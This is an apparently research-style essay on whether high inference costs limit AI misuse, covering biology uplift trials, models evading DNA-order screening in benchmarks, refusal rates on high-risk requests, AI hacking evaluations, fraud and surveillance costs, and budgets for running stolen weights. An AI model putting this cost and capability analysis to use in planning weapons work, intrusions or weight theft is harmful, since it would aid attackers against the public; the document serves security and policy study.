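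Suppose a harmful task normally requires a model trained with 10^27 operations. By Ord's rule of thumb, someone who spends 100 times the usual amount on inference could do it with a model trained with about 4 × 10^25. A developer might have published the weights of such a model years earlier, after finding it harmless in ordinary use, and nobody can take them back.

The plateaus in inference scaling limit this effect, and so does the difficulty of checking answers in biology.

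Tests in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) show why checking matters. Reflection tested Beam, an open-weight model with about 501 billion parameters, on biology tasks that an AI agent carries out on a computer. One task involved designing pieces of DNA, and a program could check the answers. Beam succeeded in 82% of single attempts at this task and solved all ten problems when given three attempts at each.

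Another task was to get around the checks that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. Three other AI models scored Beam's answers against a marking guide. Beam averaged 27.9%, or 51.6% when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each problem. To get the higher score, a misuser would need to know which attempt was best, and someone with neither biology training nor the marking guide would usually have to guess.

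Extra computing is therefore worth less to a novice working on a biological project than to an expert who can recognise a good answer.

This also affects how much a safety test proves. Reflection used each model's highest reasoning setting but limited output to 65,536 tokens per call. That much output costs about 27 cents at $4.18 per million tokens, and a determined misuser could spend far more on a single question.

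### What a year of advice costs

Suppose someone asks a model 100 questions a day for a year. Each request uses 10,000 input tokens, enough for the question, some documents and the earlier conversation. Each answer takes 5,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning. Assume the provider charges $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens, roughly twice what Mistral charges for Large 4.

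The year's 36,500 questions use 365 million input tokens and 182.5 million output tokens. The cost is

365 × $1.36 + 182.5 × $4.18 = $496 + $763 = about $1,260.

The yearly bill of $1,259 is about what the $120-an-hour software engineer in METR's chart earns in ten and a half hours. If the answers have to be m times longer to be good enough, the bill becomes $496 + m × $763.

| Output tokens per question | Multiple of normal output | Cost of one question | Cost of a year at 100 questions a day |
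|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 3 cents | $1,260 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 22 cents | $8,100 |
| 500,000 | 100 | $2.10 | $77,000 |
| 5 million | 1,000 | $21 | $763,000 |
| 50 million | 10,000 | $209 | $7.6 million |

Cost starts to limit steady daily use somewhere between the second and fourth rows of the table. A person with $10,000 to spend could afford about 12 times the normal output on every question, and a group with $1 million about 1,300 times. At 10,000 times the normal output, daily use costs more than most private groups could raise or hide.

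But few projects need that much computing for every question. Someone who asks the usual 100 questions a day and uses 10,000 times the normal output on 20 hard problems during the year pays about $4,200 extra, for a total of around $5,400. Cost is therefore almost no barrier for anyone who can tell which of their questions are hard.

Each answer would have to be extremely expensive to stop someone who needs only a few. Ten hours on a system like Ord's $10,000-an-hour example would cost $100,000, which would stop most individuals and some small groups but not a well-funded group. The cost would stop nobody if a cheaper model could answer the same questions, or if the developer had distilled the expensive model's abilities into a smaller one.

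The table lists a provider's prices, but someone with stolen or altered weights may have to run the model privately. At the normal rate, 100 questions a day need half a million output tokens. The $20,000 server that generates 16.5 tokens a second would take about eight and a half hours a day to produce them. Four B200 chips, rented for $16 an hour in total and generating 36 tokens a second, would take just under four hours and cost about $62 a day, or $22,500 a year. That is 18 times the provider's price, but less than a year's wages for a laboratory technician in a rich country.

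The bottom row may overstate the cost for a group with good engineers. At 10,000 times the normal output, 100 questions a day need about 58,000 tokens a second, almost exactly the rate eight B200 chips reached with DeepSeek R1 in NVIDIA's benchmark. Renting eight chips for a year at $4 an hour each costs about $280,000, far below the row's $7.6 million. This assumes a model as light as R1, well-tuned software and chips that are always busy. A group that reached only a tenth of the speed would pay about $2.8 million.

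### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The low price of the answers matters only if they help people do harm. The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people in the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques in the study. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to catch dangerous requests.

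The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and used only harmless materials. Staff told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it. They had to choose what they needed from a list that also contained irrelevant items, and nobody coached them.

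Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The partial results look somewhat better for AI. In keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group than in the internet group had completed the step.

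Very few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. For completing the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, which would raise the internet group's completion rate from 6.6% to about 8.7%, or about two more people in every hundred.

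The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, while biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. It is fairly good evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

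### Money was not what held the novices back

People in the trial's AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and their individual totals over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. The imaginary user in the example above uses 1.5 million tokens in a single day, more than the heaviest real user did in the whole eight weeks.

At the example's prices, 1.4 million tokens would cost less than $6, even if all were output tokens. If the count left out 90% of the tokens actually used, such as hidden reasoning tokens, the bill would still be under $60. The laboratory, the equipment and eight weeks of work would have cost far more.

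People who used the models more did not clearly do better on the cell task. Hong and colleagues estimated that heavier use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with a range from 0.71 to 2.73. This comparison is weaker than the main one, because the study did not randomly assign token use and people who were struggling might have asked more questions. Still, it suggests that a bigger computing budget would have helped these novices little.

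The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Novices had trouble spotting the errors or knowing what to ask next. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching a demonstration than by reading text.

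A real misuser would have more to do than the trial's participants, who were given a working laboratory, did not have to find suppliers, and attempted the steps separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. But a real misuser could also work for longer than eight weeks, study at home, recruit someone with training, and use newer models. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

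### Planning on paper

Reflection ran a later trial on open-weight models before it released Beam. It recruited people with no more than an undergraduate education and no background in STEM. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a larger Chinese model. Each had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a virus from a past pandemic, with no help except the model. An expert marked the plans against 14 criteria, and no one did any laboratory work.

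Seventeen of the 20 people scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, and the median was zero in both groups. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score.

Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but its evidence is too weak for so firm a conclusion. The trial had no group without AI, so it could at most show a difference between the two models. Reflection also had a commercial interest in finding its own model safe to release, though it reported how small the sample was. And the average may be the wrong measure. If one novice in ten can get a long way in an afternoon, a misuser with several recruits would use the best plan, provided they could recognise it.

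The test was also short, at five hours, and it was a planning exercise, so nobody could learn from a failed experiment. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Stronger effects on computer-based work

AI seems to help novices much more with biology tasks done at a desk than with laboratory work. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a 2026 study found that novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. This figure is not directly comparable to the 1.4 from the laboratory trial, which measures success at physical tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest a difference in uplift. The review also says that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more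 precise questions and judge the answers.

On some desk tasks, the user may need little skill. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments, and evading the screening of DNA orders. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three tasks. The agents did well where published methods existed and less well on a task that needed new reasoning.

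Downloadable models now have much of this knowledge. Reflection tested 13 open-weight models on 100 questions about practical laboratory work with human pathogens. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, with Beam highest, while the expert biologists who took parts of the same test had a median score below 31%. Stored at 4.6 bits per parameter, as in Mistral's official Large 4 file, Beam's weights would take about 290 GB and fit on two B200 chips, which rent for about $8 an hour at the price assumed earlier.

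Refusals aren't much of a barrier either. Reflection also gave the models 398 high-risk biological requests that a model serving the general public should refuse. Beam refused 64.6% of them, and ten of the 13 models refused 35.9% or fewer. The test counted any answer, whether or not it was correct or useful.

For chemical weapons, the evidence is thinner and consists mostly of demonstrations. Seger and colleagues describe a tester who used GPT-4, before its release, to produce the formula of a new, unpatented molecule and have it delivered to the tester's house. They also cite researchers who showed that ordinary drug-discovery software could help design toxic chemicals. Such specialised tools need not be large general-purpose models, so high running costs for human-level AI would not limit them. None of these cases compares people with and without a model, so they cannot show how much a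 model raises the chance of success.

Reflection rates Beam's effect on both biological and chemical weapons as "Limited", which it defines as no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. The rating is therefore a poor measure of absolute danger. If each new release is compared only with models already available, small increases in danger could add up without any model getting a worse rating.

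### What still stands in the way

The low cost of answers removes one barrier, but to use a biological or chemical weapon, a group would still need materials, a place to work, hands-on skill, time, and the ability to avoid discovery. A model can supply knowledge and help with planning and diagnosing mistakes, but it can't obtain controlled materials or keep a cell culture free of contamination for a month.

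The value of expert advice depends on the weapon. It would do little for a group trying to make a nuclear weapon, which would still face the huge industrial task of enriching uranium. Biological weapons depend more on expertise and less on industrial plant, which is why writers worried about AI misuse discuss them so often. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had plenty of money, but its biological weapons failed, largely because its members did not understand what they were working with. Good answers from an AI model might have made a difference to a group like that, and it could easily have paid for them.

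The person who gains most from a few cheap answers is therefore probably someone who already has a laboratory and some training but lacks one or two pieces of knowledge, rather than the complete novice of the laboratory trial. No trial described here tested people with that background using current models. The running cost would not stop them unless the answers they need are available only from a system priced like Ord's $10,000-an-hour example.

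Misusers may also need less hands-on skill. Liu and colleagues found that AI agents were already better than the median expert at writing code for laboratory robots, and a robot running good code does not depend on its user's manual skill. But the test covered only the code, and a misuser would still need access to the robot and the materials.

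## Misuse that needs many copies or long runs

Running cost matters most when a misuser needs thousands of attempts, or a model that works day and night. For that kind of misuse,

total cost = (cost per attempt ÷ success rate) × number of targets.

An attempt is one try by the model at the whole job, such as breaking into a company's network. The part in brackets is the cost per success from the earlier discussion of failed attempts, and the number of targets is how many successes the misuser wants. At $100 per success, ten thousand targets cost $1 million.

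### The cost of one success

A low success rate can be falsely reassuring, because repeating a task until the model succeeds may still be cheap. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two examples from the company's own tests of AI hacking ability. A leading model solved one cryptography challenge in only 1.7% of its runs, but each run cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224. The model solved a harder network challenge in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success, and many criminals could afford either amount.

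These are averages. At a 1.7% success rate, a success takes 59 attempts on average, but someone who pays for 59 attempts still has a 36% chance of getting nothing. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 175 attempts, or $670. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Results average out over thousands of targets, so the formula suits high-volume misuse better than a single attack.

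The misuser also has to decide when to give up on an attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran cyber tests with Irregular using much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's case. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. Attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

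AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Short attempts would use an average of 40 million tokens per success (2 million ÷ 0.05). Long attempts would use about 167 million (50 million ÷ 0.3), or somewhat less because successful attempts end early. An attacker with thousands of possible victims therefore uses fewer tokens per success by giving up quickly and trying the next one. An attacker who wants to break into one particular network may have to pay for long attempts, since the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

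### Mass fraud and disinformation

Fraud and propaganda seem like misuses that high inference cost could limit, because they reach thousands of people. Puri (2026) estimates the computing they need in detail in *Small models, big threats*, a position paper from the research organisation RAND. Puri broke four real cases or types of crime into the texts, images and audio that an AI model would have to generate, and measured the computing for each piece on a V100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip several generations old.

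| Campaign | Historical case | What Puri simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted email fraud | Fraudsters posing as employees cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 emails over 15 to 30 days |
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts over 15 to 30 days |
| Sexual extortion | DeepNude, a 2019 program that made fake nude images from photos of clothed people | 75,000 to 150,000 images over 50 to 100 days |
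| Voice-cloning fraud | Phone scams that copy the voice of someone the victim knows | A live conversation with a reply every 1 to 2 seconds |

Puri's simulations drew at random from ranges like these, and from language models of 2 to 30 billion parameters, to get a spread of estimates for each campaign. He then multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for work the simulations left out, such as looking up details about victims or generating hidden reasoning tokens, and divided the lower estimates by ten because newer software runs models more efficiently.

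For every campaign, one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could supply most of the estimated range of computing power. Ten V100s would provide more than the upper estimate for any of the four campaigns, and Puri says a buyer could get such a cluster on eBay for thousands of dollars. He found that ordinary business and research uses need more computing than the campaigns do. One academic experiment on protein structures used enough to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content, so a computing limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a lot of legitimate work.

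The main caveat, which Puri acknowledges, is that nobody has fully shown that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can carry out these campaigns. He cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters persuaded people on political questions better than a human control group, and studies in which people spotted AI-generated faces or voices only about 60% of the time. The evidence on targeted emails is more indirect because it comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model. Puri argues that open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena, but that site ranks models by users' preferences, which are a poor guide to how well a model deceives people.

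Even a very large model could run these campaigns at low cost because they need so little text. The largest disinformation campaign in Puri's ranges has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens, or 10 million tokens, which would cost $21 at Mistral's price for Large 4. The largest email campaign has 25,000 messages of 500 tokens and would cost about $26. A fraudster who found small models inadequate could therefore use a very large one for less than $300, even with Puri's tenfold margin. If human-level AI cost 10,000 times as much as Large 4, the emails would cost about $260,000 without the margin. That would put off a small-time criminal, but it is under 1% of what Ubiquiti lost.

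Puri's estimate covers one conversation at a time, so ten V100s might be too few for a voice-fraud gang that wants to make a thousand calls at once. But the bill would still be small. A model that generates 30 tokens a second, the top of Puri's range, produces 108,000 tokens an hour, which would cost about 23 cents at Large 4's price. A thousand calls would cost about $230 an hour, plus the cost of running the speech models, which are small.

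Puri's study shows that computing needs would not stop these campaigns, but not that the campaigns would succeed. It assumes that the email fraudsters already have access to the company's email accounts, and it leaves out the work of getting 13,000 social media accounts past a platform's checks. Puri describes the Brexit posts as "thought to have influenced" a major political event, but the amount of computing involved is not evidence that they changed anyone's vote. A fraudster would still have to get access, avoid detection and collect the money.

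### Breaking into networks

Breaking into a network takes far more tokens than writing a convincing email, because the model has to work through many steps and read the result of each one. AISI tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model gets up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

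Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

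AISI did not give a price for these attempts, so the cost per success has to be estimated from other figures. A blog post, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), puts a Mythos attempt at $12,500. This prices every token in the budget at $125 per million, which is probably far too high because most of an agent's tokens are cheap cached input. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives about $85 for a 100-million-token attempt by Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or 85 cents per million. The table also includes an assumed price between these two, set at five times the Opus figure.

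| Cost of one attempt | Cost per success at 3 in 10 | Cost per success at 6 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $85 (AISI's figure for Opus) | $283 | $142 |
| $425 (assumed) | $1,417 | $708 |
| $12,500 (blog post's figure for Mythos) | $41,667 | $20,833 |

A human expert paid $120 an hour for 20 hours would cost $2,400. The model is already cheaper than that, unless the blog post's price is right. The newer version halved the cost per success at the same price per token.

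Someone with stolen weights would probably pay a similar amount. If 2% of the 100 million tokens are output, the model has to generate 2 million tokens. At the same 36 tokens a second as before, four rented B200 chips would take about 15 hours and cost around $250, plus the time to process new input. If 6 in 10 attempts succeed, each success would cost roughly $410.

Real networks are harder targets than AISI's, which had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, and which the model could access from the start. AISI says it therefore cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Suppose good defences cut the success rate from 60% to 1%. At $425 an attempt, the cost per success would rise from $708 to $42,500, and the cost of breaking into 1,000 networks would rise from about $700,000 to $42.5 million. For an attacker who needs many victims,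 ordinary security work can raise the cost per success as much as a sixtyfold rise in token prices would.

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* argues that defenders must spend more tokens finding their own weaknesses than attackers will spend exploiting them. This assumes that attacks keep improving as the attacker spends more. In AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, they kept improving up to 100 million tokens. But McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the newer version levelled off within that budget, after completing a high share of the steps but not all of them. Once a model has levelled off, more money buys extra attempts, which help only if the attacker can keep trying.

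Attackers often can't retry against a single valuable target. Irregular notes that a failed attempt may alert the defenders or close off the way in, and that a state-backed group may also face political consequences. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate of each attempt. If p is 0.3, the chance is 30% with one attempt and 66% with three. If the defenders notice after the first attempt, the attacker needs a more reliable model, and a larger budget for further attempts doesn't help.

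The cheapest models did too poorly on the long attack for their low price to matter. An attempt costs an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best models of its time. The expected cost of a completed attack is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, so it has no finite value if a model never finishes.

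The gap was smaller on shorter hacking tasks, where GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Criminals can therefore get cheap help with simple intrusions from open-weight models, but long attacks still seem to need the newest closed models.

McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in individual hacking tasks. Newer models solved harder tasks, solved them more reliably, and used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. In the formula, a better model raises the success rate, sometimes from zero, and lowers the cost of an attempt. This makes frontier weights worth stealing for someone who plans long attacks, even though each attempt uses a lot of computing.

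### Watching a whole population

Puri lists mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones among the threats where more computing directly means more harm, and he accepts that limits on computing would help against them. He does not estimate how much computing surveillance takes, but it can be roughly calculated.

Suppose each person in a country of 50 million produces 5,000 tokens (about 3,750 words) of messages and transcribed phone calls a day, and a model reads all of it and writes a daily 100-token note on each person. At Large 4's prices, reading costs 0.35 cents per person per day and the note costs 0.02 cents. The total is about $1.35 per person per year, or $68 million for the country. At 250 words a minute, human readers would need 15 minutes per person per day, which would require about 1.6 million full-time readers.

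If the reading needed a model 100 times as expensive, it would cost $6.8 billion. A government could avoid most of that cost by using two models. A small model at a tenth of Large 4's price could read everything for about $7 million a year and pass 1% of it to the expensive model, which would cost another $68 million. The total of $75 million is about 10% more than the cost of using Large 4 for everything.

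The small model would make mistakes. If it monitored 50 million people and wrongly flagged one in a thousand each day, the expensive model or police officers would have 50,000 false alarms a day to check. It would also miss some people. A government that wants a general picture of dissent, or wants people to feel watched, may not mind these errors much.

The cost of computing would be a bigger obstacle to closer surveillance, in which a capable AI agent follows each person, investigates their contacts and plans what to do about them. One hour of this work per person per day would cost $18 billion a year at $1 an hour, or $1.8 trillion at $100 an hour. A government could still afford to watch a few thousand chosen people this way, and some secret police forces already do so with human staff.

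All of this requires access to the country's messages and phone calls. A government may have that access, but a criminal group with stolen weights would not, so the cost of computing matters here mainly for states.

### Building better AI with stolen weights

A thief could also run many copies of a stolen model as AI researchers to build a better model. This could be the most valuable use of human-level weights, and it takes by far the most computing of the four.

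Anthropic's own operations give an idea of the scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that Anthropic published in September 2026. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and a monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions that month. OpenAI says its researchers also use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once.

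If an agent reads 100,000 cached tokens and 2,000 new ones and writes 1,000 for each of the billion decisions, a month's work at Large 4's prices would cost roughly $7 million for cached input, $1.4 million for new input and $2.1 million for output. The total is $10.5 million a month, or about $126 million a year. At 85 cents per million tokens, the rate implied by AISI's figure for Opus, the same work would cost around $1 billion a year.

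An estimate based on memory gives a similar scale. ApX lists 352 KB per token for Mistral Large 3, so a 100,000-token record takes about 35 GB of working memory. Thirty thousand agents would need over a million gigabytes, which would fill about 5,900 B200 chips, not counting the weights. Renting those chips at $4 an hour each would cost about $206 million a year. A skilled operator could cut this cost by moving the records of waiting agents to cheaper memory. A thief without that skill who gave each agent its own four chips would need 120,000 chips and pay $4.2 billion a year.

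These figures do not include experiments. Like human researchers, AI agents doing AI research need chips to train and test models to see which ideas work. A thief would then have to pay for the final training run of the improved model.

A thief who takes only the weights would also need experienced researchers to direct the model. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of what the company measured. OpenAI describes its system as an "automated research intern" that handles well-defined tasks under human direction.

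Small research projects are much cheaper. In one AI safety project described by gentic.news, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents used 800 hours of computing and cost about $18,000. A modest company with stolen weights could pay for many such projects. But the project had a score to aim for, and according to the same account, people are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising a dead end.

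Running cost is a serious obstacle to a thief who wants to overtake Anthropic with a stolen model, but a much weaker one to a thief who wants to catch up. A rival company trying to catch up with last year's best model could get a lot out of a few hundred agents. Overtaking Anthropic is harder because the stolen copy stays the same while Anthropic keeps improving its own model with 30,000 agents or more. A thief with a tenth as many agents would probably fall further behind each month.

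### Where the barrier is strongest

High inference cost hinders misuse most when the misuser needs both a frontier model and a lot of computing. Someone who can manage with a weaker model can avoid the high price by using one, and someone who needs only a few answers can pay it. The table shows what would happen in each of the four examples if the model used cost 100 times as much to run.

| Use | Needs a frontier model? | Cost at the prices above | Cost at 100 times the price |
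|---|---|---|---|
| Text for one disinformation campaign | No | $21 | $2,100 |
| Breaking into 1,000 weakly defended networks | Yes, if the attacks are long | about $700,000 | about $70 million |
| Reading a country's messages for a year | Mostly no | $68 million | $6.8 billion |
| Matching Anthropic's agents for a year | Yes | $126 million to $1 billion | $13 billion to $100 billion |

The last column overstates the cost barrier for propaganda and surveillance, since those misusers could switch to cheaper models. Cheaper models are not currently an option for large-scale AI research or long attacks on many networks, and the research costs far more. Cost is a less reliable barrier to the attacks than to the research, because an attacker can start with a few networks and use the proceeds to pay for more attacks, while a research programme may spend for a year before it produces a better model.

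## What thieves, terrorists and small states can afford

The cost argument works only if misusers can't pay to run the model. An intelligence agency could easily pay a bill that would ruin a lone hacker, so whether the argument holds depends on the misuser's budget. Criminal gangs and terrorist groups don't publish accounts, so the nearest substitute is computer security researchers' estimates of what different attackers could spend on stealing a model.

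### Five levels of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defines five levels of attack. The levels classify operations rather than groups, so a cheap, untargeted attempt by a skilled group can fall at a low level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same levels to the theft of research methods and lists the people, time and money involved at each level.

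The lowest level of attacker is one person with some security training, several days and up to $1,000. The second is one capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. The third is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and it covers well-known criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Many state-backed hacking groups and foreign intelligence agencies work at the fourth level, with 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. The top level is 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion, and only the most capable states reach it, for a handful of operations.

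These sums pay for the theft. The table assumes that each attacker could raise the same amount again for computing, and shows how long that second sum would last at three hourly prices. Four rented B200 chips, at $16 an hour in total, can hold Mistral Large 4. Forty chips, at $160 an hour, could hold a model ten times its size. The last column uses Ord's hypothetical early human-level system, at $10,000 an hour.

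| Attacker | Budget | At $16 an hour | At $160 an hour | At $10,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | $1,000 | 2.6 days | 6 hours | 6 minutes |
| Lone professional | $10,000 | 26 days | 2.6 days | 1 hour |
| Crime group or well-funded terrorists | $1 million | 7 years | 8.5 months | 100 hours |
| State group, ordinary operation | $10 million | 71 years | 7 years | 1,000 hours |
| Major state, top priority | $1 billion | 7,100 years | 710 years | 100,000 hours |

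Using one machine for 710 years is equivalent to using 710 machines for one year. Running a single conversation, four chips produce about 130,000 tokens an hour. At that rate, the amateur could get about 8 million tokens from Large 4, and the crime group about 8 billion. Someone with enough parallel work to fill the chips could get perhaps 80 times as much.

Setup would take up some of the amateur's six hours on the larger machine. If copying the weights across and getting the software working takes four hours, that costs $640 and leaves a little over two hours to run the model.

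RAND treated running costs as minor. It estimated that computing for inference cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, or $5 per million, and concluded that abusing a stolen model without restrictions was "eminently feasible". In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led the work, compared half a cent per thousand tokens with the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

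That estimate dates from before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and it is closer to a provider's cost than to a thief's. Running a single conversation on four rented chips costs about $120 per million tokens, 24 times the estimate. Even at that price, a 5,000-token answer costs 60 cents. An answer that needs 10,000 times as many tokens costs $6,000, which is too much for the amateur, but the crime group could afford about 166 of them.

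RAND's levels also suggest that most groups able to steal a frontier model could pay to run it. A company with good basic security should stop most attackers with $10,000 or less, so successful thieves will usually be groups with $1 million or more.

Insiders are the main exception. An employee may have direct access to the weights but only personal savings to spend on chips. High running costs might well stop that employee from using the model, but he or she could still sell the file or publish it for ideological reasons.

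### Renting an open model, running a stolen one

Someone who wants to use an open model does not need hardware, because commercial hosts run the popular ones and charge by the token. At Mistral's price for Large 4, the amateur's $1,000 would buy about 476 million output tokens, nearly 60 times as many as it buys in a single conversation on four rented chips.

A company that hosts an open model can see its users' requests. Someone who wants privacy, or a copy without refusals, can instead run the model on a rented machine, where the cloud company knows who is paying but usually does not look at the content, or on their own machine, where nobody else sees the requests. The developer of a closed model can see much more. In 2026, Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned and reported their accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight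 AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Someone who steals a model's weights can't use a reputable host, so they have to pay more to run the model privately. This disadvantage lasts only while no one else has the weights. If someone posts them online, the model is in effect open, though reputable hosts would still refuse to serve it.

A thief could also host the model and sell access to it. If a gang rented forty chips for $160 an hour and served 80 customers at a time, each customer would need to pay only $2 an hour to cover the chips. Sharing chips this way would remove much of the cost barrier for small misusers. But it would also create a service with many customers and regular payments, which police could infiltrate or shut down more easily than 80 separate machines. A state that stole a model for its own use would have good reason not to share it.

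### Criminals

High running costs come closest to stopping a lone criminal. Suppose one gets a leaked model that fits on four B200 chips and is as good at hacking as the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. By the earlier estimate, an attempt on AISI's test network would cost about $250 and succeed 60% of the time. A budget of $10,000 would pay for 40 attempts, of which about 24 would succeed.

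Against well-defended networks, the success rate might be 1%, and the same 40 attempts would then have only a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. A lone criminal could lose all the money they put in and be unable to afford another try.

An organised group with $1 million could make 4,000 attempts and, at the 1% rate, expect about 40 successes, at a computing cost of $25,000 per success. If it extorts more than that from the average victim, it makes a profit on the computing and can pay for more attempts. Its budget is therefore more like starting capital than a limit, and a higher price per token mostly raises the size of victim worth attacking.

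At $10,000 an hour, the group's $1 million buys only 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one full-time expert's work. The group would probably save the expensive system for the hardest step of an attack on one rich target and use cheaper models for the rest.

### Terrorist organisations

RAND puts well-funded terrorist organisations in the $1 million group with major criminal gangs. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the plot behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost $400,000 to $500,000. A group that spent $500,000 on computing could run the forty-chip model continuously for about four months.

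Few groups would need that long, since a year of daily expert questions to a hosted open model costs less than $2,000.

Unlike criminals, terrorists do not earn money from a successful attack, so they can't use the proceeds to pay for more computing. They also have fewer skilled people than criminals do. RAND's $1 million category assumes ten experienced security professionals, and most terrorist groups have nothing like that. Running a model across forty connected chips takes some engineering, though an ordinary open model could probably help a beginner through much of it.

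A well-known terrorist group can't rent chips under its own name. It would need a front company or a supporter with a clean record, and the authorities could discover either one. The group's main difficulty in running a large model is therefore probably staying hidden. The price would stop it only if getting dangerous answers required something like Ord's $10,000-an-hour system, where $500,000 buys 50 hours.

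### Small states

Small states can be rich by these standards. RAND cites a 2015 news report that North Korea spent 10% to 20% of its military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations. The figure is old and uncertain, but 5% of the lower end would be $20 million a year, enough to rent fourteen of the forty-chip machines all year, though providers might refuse to rent them to North Korea.

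Leicht's *The Politics of Inference Scaling* argues that a country's economy needs much more computing than its spies do. Many governments outside the US and China had assumed they could leave model training to others, run free open models, buy access to closed ones at competitive prices, and earn their money from applications. This seemed safe because running a model took much less equipment than training one.

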